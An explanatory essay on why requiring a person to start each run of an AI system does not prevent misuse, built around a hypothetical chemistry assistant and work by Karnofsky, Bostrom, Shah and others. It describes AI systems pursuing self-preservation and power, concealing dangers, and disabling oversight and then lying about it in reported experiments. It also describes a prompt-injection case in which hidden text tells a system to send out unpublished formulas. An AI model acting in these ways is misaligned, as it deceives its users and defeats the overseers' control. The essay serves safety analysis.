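# Why requiring a human to start an AI system does not stop malicious users

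## What it means for an AI system to run only when a person asks

A request-only AI system runs only when a person gives it a question or an order. It computes a result, then stops until the next request. Calculators, search engines and most office software work the same way. Human initiation is the requirement that a person start each run, and the requester is the person who starts it.

Much of AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, is concerned with systems that act on their own goals. People who expect AI to surpass human ability have asked how anyone could control such a system if it were cleverer than its makers. One proposed answer is to build a system that responds when a person asks and otherwise sits idle. This is a strong response to the danger of AI pursuing its own goals, but it doesn't address people who ask for something harmful.

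### The route planner

Much of the vocabulary, including the terms "tool" and "agent", goes back to a dispute about a charity called the Singularity Institute. The Institute held that a superhuman AI would probably pursue some goal single-mindedly, so researchers had to work out beforehand how to give it a benign one. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the Institute to donors. One of his objections was that its staff had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

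Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can then print the route, send it to a phone, or change the settings to see another. The program is not driven to maximise any quantity, although an observer could describe its behaviour as if it were. Karnofsky argued that there is therefore no reason to expect it to trick the driver.

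Karnofsky then described an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also score well on P. Programmers can swap one second step for the other wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky thought this was possible in nearly all modern software. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence in general involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them.

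Suppose a chemist at a drug company asks a request-only system how to make a new painkiller. P might be the amount of product per dollar spent, D the published record of chemical reactions, and A a sequence of reactions that ends in the painkiller. As a tool, the system displays the sequence, the expected yield at each stage, the by-products and a few alternatives. As an agent, it runs the same calculation and then sends commands to a robotic laboratory, which makes the compound.

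Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a few lines of code a year earlier, in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute. The program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) first turns the user's input into a scoring function. It then goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each from the data, scores that outcome, and keeps the action that has scored highest so far. Finally, it reports the highest-scoring action.

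The data stay fixed throughout. In the 2012 post, Karnofsky added that if more data would help, a tool can display a suggestion to collect them. The chemistry system would display a message that a solubility test would decide between two solvents, but it would not order the test. The requester supplies the scoring function. The program does not specify which results are valuable, so it has nothing to score until someone makes a request.

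### Oracles and agents

The other common term is oracle, which writers have used in two ways. In the Singularity Institute's discussions, as Karnofsky read them, an oracle was an AI with a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and the AI would act to get the highest score. People would either confine this AI and extract answers from it, or design the utility function so carefully that answering helpfully scored highest. Karnofsky's tool has no utility function.

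The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "oracle" more broadly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, summarising the book's chapter on these systems for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*, describes an oracle as a system that only answers questions. It might be a tool without goals or an agent allowed only to answer. Bostrom also described a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign, which acts on its own in the world, perhaps towards distant objectives.

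Bostrom's broad sense of "oracle" is more convenient because it covers any AI that only answers questions, whatever goes on inside it. A tool AI works out an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. An agent carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. The chemistry system that displays a synthesis is both an oracle and a tool. The version with the robotic laboratory is an agent, or in Bostrom's terms a genie.

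### Who starts, who carries out, who checks

Karnofsky's two sets of instructions differ only in their last step, and neither specifies who starts the program. The Google Maps example combines three features that designers can vary separately, as some variants of the chemistry system show. Google Maps runs only when someone asks, leaves the driving to the driver, and lets the driver judge the route beforehand.

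| Chemistry system | Who starts the run | Who carries out the synthesis | Who checks the plan beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displays a synthesis when asked | The chemist | The chemist | The chemist |
| Makes the compound when asked | The chemist | A robotic laboratory | Nobody |
| Shows its plan when asked, then makes the compound if the chemist approves | The chemist | A robotic laboratory | The chemist |
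| Reads new papers every night and proposes syntheses | A timer | The chemist | The chemist |
| Makes more of the compound whenever stocks run low | A sensor | A robotic laboratory | Nobody |

Every system that the chemist starts is request-only, including the one that goes on to make the compound without anyone looking at the plan. A system that a person starts can therefore still act with a good deal of autonomy once it is running. A system can also run without a person starting it and leave every decision to people. Grace imagined what she called an autonomous tool, an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes readable books about them without pursuing any particular outcome. The nightly paper-reader in the table is similar.

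Programs that start themselves are ordinary. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a page that reprints the tool argument for discussion, cited scripts that check on servers and send mail under certain conditions, and the robot that cleaned the commenter's living room. Turning a request-only system into such a program can also take little work. Tallinn asked Karnofsky to imagine a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks an oracle which packets of data to send across the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The master program presumably sends each one, while the oracle still only answers questions. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he doubted that sending packets would achieve as much as a well-funded human could.

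The definition of human initiation has to apply to each run. In Tallinn's loop, a person started the master program once, and after that a program started everything. If that one act were enough, every computer system ever switched on would satisfy the requirement.

The check is the hardest of the three features to pin down, because a person can be in a position to check a plan and still not know what it will do. Stuart Armstrong makes this point in *Tools versus agents*. The best plan for a large aim will rarely have a plain description. It may consist of funding one laboratory, writing to one politician and typing a particular series of commands, so the person judging it depends almost entirely on a summary. Armstrong argues that this moves most of the difficulty into the summary. Its designers need a standard for a good summary, and a bad standard, such as whether people will later agree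 that the summary was good, could favour plans that change people so that they agree. His argument assumes a superintelligent system, and a chemist reading a five-step synthesis is much better placed to judge the plan. But a chemist reading a five-hundred-step synthesis, in a branch of chemistry where the system knows more than any colleague, begins to face the problem Armstrong describes.

Checking also takes time, and people tend to give it up. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen calculated that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each automated share-trading decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make trading more than twice as fast. He described a similar change in chess played by teams of humans and computers. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders, but later the humans introduced blunders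 themselves, sometimes by misclicking. Grace noted that consulting a person daily is a small burden, while requiring a person to decide every internal step is ruinous. A firm under this pressure would presumably give up the detailed check first and the initial request last, since the request takes one sentence and the firm has to say what it wants anyway.

### The case for waiting until asked

Designing an AI system to run only when a person asks is a response to the worry that a capable system with a goal may become dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points to arguments and case studies suggesting that an agent is likely to acquire dangerous intermediate goals, such as preserving itself and gaining power, whatever goal it began with. For example, a chemistry agent with the standing goal of raising yields would have a use for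 more equipment, more money and an uninterrupted power supply. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it couldn't raise yields while off.

A request-only tool breaks this chain at the start. It receives a question, ranks some syntheses, displays them and stops. Between runs it has no unfinished project that more equipment would advance, and during a run its only goal is the one in the request, so it has no reason to pursue a goal that nobody chose. Karnofsky called it a category error to say that such a program wants anything. He allowed that it might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deception, and he thought people could inspect its reasoning and test it in ways that would be dangerous with an agent. He concluded that an AI of general ability would be "far more safe" in tool mode while remaining extraordinarily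 useful.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) describes a similar future, in which separate AI services "just sit around" turning inputs into outputs, without the human-like goals that an independent agent would need. Bengio and his colleagues propose a similar system called Scientist AI. One part of it generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. Its developers would train it to explain events, whereas the usual methods train a system to imitate or please people. To keep it from developing goals, they would fix a training objective that does not depend on the system's effects on the world. They could also have it predict events in an imagined world where it does not exist, so that it gains nothing by making a forecast come true.

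Whether a system waits to be asked and whether it has aims are separate questions. A confined oracle with its own utility function would sit idle between questions, yet during each run it could shade its answers to suit its own ends. Grace's writer of science books, by contrast, never waits for anyone and has no aims. Karnofsky's argument rests almost entirely on the absence of aims and on the display of results to a person. Human initiation only limits the occasions on which the system does anything and guarantees that some person chose each of them.

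The claim that such a system has no aims is also the more contested one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, had argued before Karnofsky's post that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it must decide what to learn and how to pick one good answer out of an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software already performs powerful searches and only prints what it finds. Tallinn made the argument more concrete by asking what the system would do with an extremely hard question, and what would guarantee that answering it had no harmful side effects, such as taking over more hardware to finish the calculation. Karnofsky's program has a fixed list of actions and a fixed data set, and would stop at the end of the list. Whether a far more capable system would resemble that program is an empirical question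 that neither of them could settle in 2011, and the precautions in the Scientist AI proposal suggest that its designers do not assume it would.

All of this concerns harm that originates in the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the risks of advanced AI partly by who has the bad intent. It defines misalignment as harm that the AI knowingly causes against the developer's intent, as when the chemistry system recommends a synthesis and conceals that it will poison the people who carry it out. It defines misuse as harm that a user deliberately causes with the AI against the developer's wishes, as when someone asks the same system for a poison to kill a person.

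## Why a malicious requester passes the test of human initiation

Suppose the person who asks the chemistry system for a poison is herself a chemist, and she wants to kill a colleague. Until she typed her request the system did nothing, exactly as its designers intended. Now a person has asked, so it runs. The argument that human initiation doesn't protect the colleague has four steps:

1. Human initiation tests one thing, which is whether a person started the run.
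2. It therefore removes the harms that would have begun in runs that no person started.
3. In misuse, the person who wants the harm starts the run.
4. So every run that a malicious requester starts passes the test, and the requirement removes no misuse.

Each step runs into an objection, and some of the objections change the wording.

### Objections to the four steps

Making a request may change the requester's mind. The chemist has to put her aim into words, even if she disguises it, and people sometimes back out of a plan when they see it written down. But she would also have to instruct an agent that then worked for months by itself, since no system can carry out her plan without some instruction from her. A design that doesn't require human initiation therefore gives her the same chance to reconsider.

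Requiring human initiation gives some protection, because the person has to ask again for each run. Suppose a man in a rage on Friday night sets up an agent to send his former partner an abusive message every morning, with no further action from him. If the system ran only on request, he would have to ask again each day, and by Tuesday he might have stopped. Someone who wanted fifty thousand fraudulent emails would likewise have to start fifty thousand runs, unless one request could cover a thousand of them. So the requirement may reduce the number of malicious requests when the harm needs many runs, but not when one answer is enough, as it is for the chemist.

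Requiring a human to start the system may also only postpone some of the harms it would have started itself. If designers stop an oracle with aims of its own from starting runs at night, it may do some of the same harm through the answers it gives people the next day. The requirement removes only the harms that need an unrequested run, and nobody knows what fraction those would be for a very capable system.

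Almost by definition, the person who wants the harm starts the run. In their definition of misuse, Shah and colleagues give asking, modifying and deploying the AI as examples of use. But the chemist might persuade a student to make the request for her, or send him a link that submits it when he clicks. The second trick resembles a web attack described in the *Glossary* for digital identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which a person who is logged in to a bank clicks a malicious link in an email and unintentionally authorises a large transfer. If the chemist uses either trick, an innocent person starts the run, and the request still passes the test because the test requires only that a person start it.

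A user who can modify her own copy of the system can write something like Tallinn's master program, which sends the requests for her, and then requiring human initiation no longer limits even the number of runs.

Finally, a system that runs only on request may be safe because none of its users is malicious. Suppose a drug company gives such a system only to twelve chemists whom it has known for twenty years, none of whom wishes anyone harm. Nobody would misuse it, but only because the company chose its users well. The same chemists would not misuse a system that also started its own runs, and the poisoner would misuse the request-only system if the company gave it to her.

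With these changes, the claim that human initiation gives "no protection" against misuse means only that the requirement never stops a malicious request once a person has made it. She may still fail, because the system might refuse or give a wrong answer, she might lack the skill to carry out the synthesis, or the operator's records might make her afraid of arrest. None of these obstacles comes from the requirement that a person start the run.

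### What the start of a run reveals about the requester

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result. In the version that uses odds, the odds that a request is malicious after learning a fact equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio. The ratio compares how probable the fact is if the request is malicious with how probable it is if the request is benign. Here the fact is that a person started the run:

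odds of malice afterwards = odds of malice beforehand × P(person started it, if malicious) ÷ P(person started it, if benign)

On a request-only system a person starts every run, so the probability that a person started a run is 1 whether the request is malicious or not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and learning that a person started the run doesn't change the odds that the request is malicious. If one request in a million is malicious, those odds are 1 to 999,999 both before and after.

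A test changes the odds that a request is malicious only if malicious and benign requests tend to get different results. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter lets through 99% of benign requests and 10% of malicious ones. Getting through multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1, so odds of 1 to 1 million fall to roughly 1 to 9.9 million. Such a filter might be hard to build and might frustrate many honest chemists, but its result would be evidence of whether a request is malicious.

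When both timers and people can start a system's runs, learning that a person started a run makes it more likely that the run is malicious. Suppose the system handles a million runs a day, half started by timers and half by people, and one of the runs started by people is malicious. A run picked at random has a one in a million chance of being the malicious one. If a person started it, the chance is one in 500,000.

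Shah and colleagues think that examining a model is enough to assess misalignment, at least for particular inputs, because misalignment is a property of the model. Assessing misuse requires looking at the wider setting in which people use the system. Human initiation is part of the system's design, and the chemistry system has the same design whether the poisoner or her intended victim uses it.

### Presence, identity and permission

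Computer security has separate names for checks that people don't distinguish in everyday speech. The closest equivalent to human initiation is the "test of user presence" in *Web Authentication*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for logging in to websites with a device such as a security key. The user typically just touches the device, and the result is yes or no. W3C notes that this doesn't count as verifying the user, because a touch involves no fingerprint recognition, password or PIN.

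User verification, the stronger check, uses something like a PIN or a fingerprint. It indicates that the same user has come back, but it still doesn't tell the website who that user is. W3C adds that "the same user" may be several people, if they share a device and all know its PIN.

NIST uses the term "authentication intent" for a step, such as pressing a button, that confirms that a person means to log in. The step is meant to protect the owner of a login device from logins they didn't start, which malware on their computer could otherwise use to let an attacker in.

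Human initiation could do the same for an AI system, provided the system can tell a person's request from a program's. Suppose an outsider plants malware on the drug company's computers and uses it to run the chemistry system at night. If someone must press a physical button to start each run, the malware fails, and in this one case the requirement stops a malicious person. But it protects the company's account rather than the people the outsider wants to hurt, since he can still start runs himself if he can open his own account.

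Authentication and authorisation are two further checks. NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before allowing access. One of NIST's definitions of authorisation is verifying that a requested action or service is approved for a specific entity. For example, authentication verifies that the person at the keyboard is the chemist she claims to be, and authorisation checks her request against a rule about what she may ask for.

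| Check | What a positive result establishes | What happens to the poisoner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human initiation, or a test of user presence | Somebody asked, or touched the device | She passes |
| User verification | The same user has returned, though several people may share the device | She passes on her own device |
| Authentication | She controls the account she claims | She passes on her own account |
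| Authorisation | The rules allow this account to make this request | She fails if the rules forbid it |

If a malicious requester is truthful about who she is, only authorisation can turn her away. That requires a suitable rule, for example that only the toxicology group may ask about poisons, and a poisoner who works in that group would still satisfy it. Calling a request "authorised" because a person made it confuses human initiation, the first row of the table, with authorisation, the last. The mistake is easy to make in a small office, where the firm has already approved everyone who can reach the keyboard.

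### How much harm the requirement removes

The requirement may still be very valuable, depending on how much of the expected harm (the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability) comes from runs that no person started. Let S be the expected harm from those runs, including runs started by malware. Let W be the expected harm from unwanted conduct in runs that a person requested, such as an answer that conceals a danger, and let M be the expected harm from misuse. If the requirement removes all of S and changes nothing else, it removes S/(S+W+M) of the expected harm.

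The two profiles below use made-up numbers that add up to 100.

| | A system likely to act by itself | A system that mostly attracts misusers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm from runs nobody started (S) | 60 | 10 |
| Unwanted conduct in requested runs (W) | 20 | 30 |
| Misuse (M) | 20 | 60 |
| Share of harm removed | 60% | 10% |
| Harm that remains | 40 | 90 |
| Misuse as a share of what remains | 50% | 67% |

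Requiring human initiation leaves the amount of misuse unchanged in both columns. A developer has good reason to require it for the first kind of system but would gain little from it for the second. Much of the disagreement about how far the requirement makes AI safe is probably about which column describes the system in question. People who expect AI to develop strong goals of its own will put a large number in S, while those who expect it to remain an obedient tool as it grows more capable will put the large number in M.

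The formula favors the requirement by assuming that it prevents all self-started harm. If a quarter of that harm came back later as unwanted conduct in requested runs, the requirement would reduce total harm by 45% in the first profile and 7.5% in the second.

Growth in use requires a larger correction. Suppose a company judges its system safe because it waits to be asked, and so opens it to many more people. Unwanted conduct and misuse would both tend to grow with the number of requests. In the first profile, use would have to reach two and a half times its original level before expected harm returned to 100. In the second, an increase of only a ninth would be enough. Whether companies reason this way is an empirical question.

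Some ways of reducing an AI's unwanted conduct might make it more useful for misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider a hypothetical AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. They argue that if such an AI faithfully pursues human goals, it will work towards bad outcomes whenever those humans have malicious goals, while an AI that doesn't follow its operators' wishes would be useless to a would-be dictator because he couldn't rely on it. They think this trade-off varies with the technique, and that some approaches could in principle avoid it. They also observe that if several people have access to such an AI, any one of them could try to use it to subjugate everyone else.

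### A hundred people among a hundred million

Even a tiny fraction of malicious users can make many harmful requests when a system has enough users. Suppose a system that acts only on request has 100 million users, one in a million of them is malicious, and each user makes ten requests a day. If all the requests from the 100 malicious users are harmful, the system receives 1,000 harmful requests a day among a billion in total. A person starts every one of the billion, so the 1,000 harmful requests pass the test of human initiation along with the rest.

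Most of the 100 will probably fail. If each has a 1% chance of causing serious harm with the system's help over some period, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

The result depends heavily on the 1% figure. If each person had a 0.01% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 1%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 100 people relied on the same trick, so that they all succeeded or all failed, the chance of any success would be only 1%. The average number of successes would still be one, because all 100 people would succeed in that 1% of cases.

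The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, but there is an argument for expecting some such people in any large population. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is the nuclear bomb, which takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if it had taken a battery, a metal object and some glass instead.

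Bostrom's answer was that many cities would be destroyed, although almost everyone would be horrified at the idea. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do such a thing, out of ideological hatred, revenge, extortion or mental illness, or just to see what would happen. By the law of large numbers, a small chance per person means a fairly predictable number of such people in a large population. Bostrom used the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if doing so badly harmed them. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belonged to this group and could not be deterred.

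The danger depends on how many of these people also have the means. Bostrom's paper is about technology in general, but the same reasoning applies to any AI system that gives a dangerous ability to anyone who asks. Requiring a human to start the system reduces neither the number of people with the motive nor the number with the means. If anything, one in a million is a low rate for more ordinary wrongdoing, because the apocalyptic residual leaves out everyone who would use a chemistry system to make illegal drugs for money, and far more people are motivated by money than by a wish to end the world.

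Bostrom estimated that improving people's dispositions enough to halve the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. An average person might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, and Bostrom treated each tenfold step in that range as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed for a catastrophe is then just as uncertain, and halving the number of willing attackers matters only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. The range from a million deaths to the whole human population spans about four tenfold steps, and a factor of two covers about 0.3 of one step, which is 8% of the range.

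The chemistry example is less extreme, because one success counts as the bad outcome. Halving the number of malicious users from 100 to 50 would lower the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 39%. With 1,000 malicious users, halving the number would lower the chance only from nearly 100% to about 99%.

Small groups are a different case, and Bostrom allowed for them. A dangerous technology may at first need special equipment and training, so that for some years only the staff of a certain type of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants for those jobs more closely could then noticeably reduce the risk. If malicious people are spread at random, at one in a million, the chance that a group contains at least one of them depends on its size:

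| People with access | Expected number who are malicious | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.000012 | about 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | practically certain |

The twelve trusted chemists are therefore a counterexample to the claim that a request-only system is bound to have malicious users. But people choose which groups to join, and someone who wants a poison has a reason to apply for a job at the laboratory with the best chemistry system. If that made malicious people a hundred times as common among applicants, and the laboratory hired without screening, 10,000 staff would be as likely to include one as a million ordinary people are, at 63%.

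The proportion of users who are malicious can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of its members, so policies against totalitarianism would shrink it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards kill her father, so the size of the effect remains a guess. But if such policies cut the rate from one in a million to one in ten million, the 100 million users would include ten malicious people instead of 100, and the chance of at least one success would fall from 63% to a little under 10%. This reduction in risk would be the same for a system that started its own runs.

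## Where misuse and misalignment are hard to separate

Misuse and misalignment are easy to tell apart when only the person or only the AI wants somebody hurt, as when a chemist asks for a poison or an AI hides one in a recipe for painkillers. They are harder to separate when an AI carries out a person's task in a far more harmful way than the person wanted, or when an honest person's request serves somebody who never used the system.

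### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues sort the risks of advanced AI into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Nobody intends the harm in the last two. In a mistake, the AI causes harm through a short series of outputs without knowing that they will cause it. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems affect one another, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented the harm.

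The chemistry system could be involved in all four:

| Area | Main source of the risk | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | Someone asks for a poison to kill a colleague |
| Misalignment | The AI is an adversary | The system knows that its recipe gives off a toxic gas and leaves this out |
| Mistakes | The world is complicated | The system recommends a compound whose dangers nobody has discovered |
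| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and the like | Every drug company replaces its chemists with such systems, and after twenty years nobody can check a synthesis |

Shah and colleagues sorted risks by features such as who has the bad intent, if anyone does, rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, so that the risks in each group would share remedies. Against a malicious user, the developer tries to keep dangerous abilities out of the user's reach. Against a misaligned AI, the developer tries to train it to have the intended goals, and also treats it like an untrusted employee in case the training fails. Ordinary safety engineering deals with most mistakes, through testing, gradual release, or a "shield" that checks each action before it takes effect. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't supply.

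Shah and colleagues warn that risk areas such as misuse and misalignment overlap and don't cover every risk. They give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) out of the company. They would address this with measures against both misuse and misalignment.

Their definition of misalignment is much wider than the word "adversary" suggests. It covers any harm whose cause lies in the model or its training, if the designers would not endorse that cause. A loan system that has learned to mark down applicants from a minority is misaligned in this sense, although it has no plan to hurt anyone. If the cause lies in circumstances that the system had no information about, the harm is a mistake, as when it tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral. So when the answer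 to "who wanted the harm?" is "the AI", it may mean only that something in the AI caused it.

Both definitions also refer to what the developer wants. If a government builds an AI and uses it to design a biological weapon, the developer and the user want the same thing, so the harm is neither misuse nor misalignment as Shah and colleagues define them. The argument about human initiation still holds, because an official who wants the weapon can start a run as easily as the poisoner can.

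### Three categories in the 2026 international report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, divides the risks into three categories. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Malfunctions are failures of AI systems or unexpected, harmful behaviour by them. Systemic risks, such as disruption to jobs and a weakening of people's ability to make their own decisions, come from widespread use across society. The report, too, warns that the categories overlap and leave some things out.

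The malfunctions category combines what Shah and colleagues call mistakes and misalignment, so people can classify cases without deciding what the AI knew. It includes both chatbots that invent legal precedents and hypothetical future systems that escape everyone's control. Combining the two loses little when assessing a human-initiation requirement, because the requirement affects both in the same way. It removes them from runs that no person started, which belong to S in the earlier calculation, but leaves them in requested runs, which belong to W.

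However, some of the malfunctions involve people who intend harm. Bengio and colleagues discuss prompt injection under malfunctions. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a website or database so that an AI agent reads them and acts against its user's intentions. They also mention, in their section on loss of control, that someone could design or instruct an AI to undermine human control. Both cases count as malfunctions because the AI system does something it should not, even though a person intended the harm.

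### Objections to the division

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, argued that the labels "misuse", "misalignment" and "accident" are less helpful once one thinks about specific scenarios. She used "misuse" for bad outcomes that the people involved wanted, "misalignment" for those that the AI wanted and its creators did not, and "accident" for those that happened through error although nobody in power wanted them.

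In one example, a man called Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy, which will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. Bob suspects that if many firms use such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as firms run petrol vehicles even when their leaders expect climate change to be catastrophic in the distant future. Eventually the AI systems use all the resources in the universe to keep a collection of 21st-century businesses successful.

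Grace asked whether the outcome was misalignment, misuse or an accident. It sounds like misalignment because the AI systems got what they wanted, and like misuse because Bob knowingly preferred a good business to a good long-term future for humanity. Legislators or the technology's makers may also have let people like Bob make that decision by accident. Grace concluded that outcomes come from many choices made for different reasons, so it may make no sense to trace them to one party's values. She thought this was a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

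The four areas classify Bob better than Grace's three labels do. Bob accepts the distant harm as a side effect but doesn't use the AI to cause it, so he isn't misusing it by Shah and colleagues' definition. If he alone refused to buy the system, other firms would carry on and the outcome would be much the same, which makes the risk structural. But Grace's objection is still partly right. The catastrophe wouldn't happen if all the Bobs refused, but it also wouldn't happen if the AI systems had no aims of their own, and calling the risk structural leaves out those aims.

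Richard Ngo went further in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, where he suggested, as a provocation, dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. He said that people now use AI systems as tools, but once the systems are agents, misusing one will mean telling it to go and do something by itself. An agent sent by a malicious person and a misaligned agent will then look the same in many ways, "except for the very first bit".

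Ngo argued that technical work on misuse and misalignment overlaps heavily. Developers need to monitor both what AI systems do and what users do with them, and many of the same tools work for each. Catching an AI that behaves well until some moment and then switches to a different policy is much the same problem as finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model. He also compared AI systems that pass each other secret messages to jailbreaking, in which a person finds an input that gets around a model's safeguards. In both cases, a person or an AI is looking for an input that makes an AI do something bad.

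The remedies that Shah and colleagues list support him to some extent. Monitoring and access limits appear under both misuse and misalignment, applied to users in the first case and to the AI in the second. They also test the two kinds of defence in similar ways. For misuse, testers play the malicious user and try to get harmful results. For misalignment, testers can prompt or retrain the model to try to cause harm itself, then see how far it gets. Training methods overlap much less. Training a model to pursue exactly its user's goals would reduce one kind of misalignment but would not stop the poisoner.

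Ngo's other complaint was that the labels "misuse" and "misalignment" are too broad to guide policy. The risk of terrorists building a biological weapon with a freely available AI is a reason to restrict such systems. But he thought that most of the worst biological weapons probably come from military programmes, and a state will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases it openly. Against a state, open release might help defenders more than attackers, so two cases of misuse could call for opposite policies. A misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas is also a different problem from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one that runs throughout a major military.

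He proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems that are trying to grab power illegitimately. He argued that outsiders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge of it. This seems a reasonable way to think about a coup, but it omits much of ordinary misuse, such as the poisoner who wants one colleague dead and has no interest in power.

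### Why the first step matters for human initiation

Requiring a human to start an AI system controls only the first step, though Ngo may be right that this step matters little for monitoring. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network and copies patient records. A criminal may have told it to. An administrator may have asked it to shorten waiting times, and it went after the records of every patient in the region because they would help. Or it may have had a standing goal of shortening waiting times and started by itself. In each case the agent might scan the network, find a password and copy the files, and software that raises an alarm whenever someone uses a stolen password would catch it. Requiring a person to start each run would block only the third case.

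Whether a blocked run happens anyway depends on who wants the harm. If the criminal had set his agent to start itself every night, the requirement would block those runs too, but he would start them himself, except on nights when he forgot or lost heart. An agent acting without a criminal's instruction can't get around the requirement this way, because it needs a person to start a run and an honest person has no reason to start one to copy those records. It might still do some of the damage during a run that someone requested for another purpose, but it can't choose when that happens.

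Requiring a human to start an AI system has no further effect once the run begins, whether the user or the system is the one seeking harm. The requirement can therefore be assessed even when it is unclear which of them is. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which researchers gave AI models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled the simulated mechanisms for overseeing them and then made false statements about what they had done. It is debatable whether the researchers' wording amounted to a request for sabotage, but the requirement would not have prevented the sabotage either way, because researchers had started the runs.

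Bob falls somewhere between the criminal and the honest administrator because he wants each run but would rather avoid their combined effect. If his AI worked only on request, it couldn't gather resources overnight on its own. But Bob would ask for a new strategy every Monday because each one makes him money, and each could give the AI a little more influence over his business. The requirement might slow the growth of that influence considerably if the AI needed to act unasked, but hardly at all if Bob was willing to approve whatever it proposed.

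### Five hard cases

Each of the hypothetical cases below covers who started the run, who wanted the harm, and whether requiring a person to start each run helped.

| Case | Who started the run | Who wanted the harm | Did the requirement help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief uses a chemist's stolen account to ask for a poison | The thief | The thief | No |
| An honest chemist submits a document that contains a hidden harmful instruction | The honest chemist | Whoever wrote the instruction | Not in that run, but it blocks later runs that the instruction tries to schedule |
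| A job that an employee scheduled months ago, before the company dismissed him, deletes the laboratory's records | A timer | The former employee | Yes, if he can no longer log in |
| A requester tries to free an AI from human control | The requester | The requester, and perhaps the AI | No |
| An honest chemist receives a recipe that injures her | The honest chemist | Nobody, or the AI | No |

A thief who uses a chemist's stolen account to ask for a poison recipe is an ordinary malicious requester, but he is hard to identify. Bengio and colleagues describe how a thief could get the login details by using AI to imitate the victim's voice and persuade a system administrator to hand them over. The company's records would then list the chemist as the requester. An investigator might wrongly accuse her, or wrongly conclude that the system produced the recipe without a request. Authorisation rules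 may not stop the thief either, since they may well allow her account to ask about poisons, but a fingerprint check at the start of each run probably would.

A hidden instruction lets someone cause harm through another person's request to an AI system. Suppose a supplier's safety document contains a line of white text on a white page that tells the system to send the company's unpublished formulas to an outside address. The chemist asks only for a summary, but the system reads her request and the document together and may obey both. The adversary is whoever planted the line, not the chemist or the AI. Bengio and colleagues explain that prompt injection is hard to defend against because the instructions arrive in outside material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

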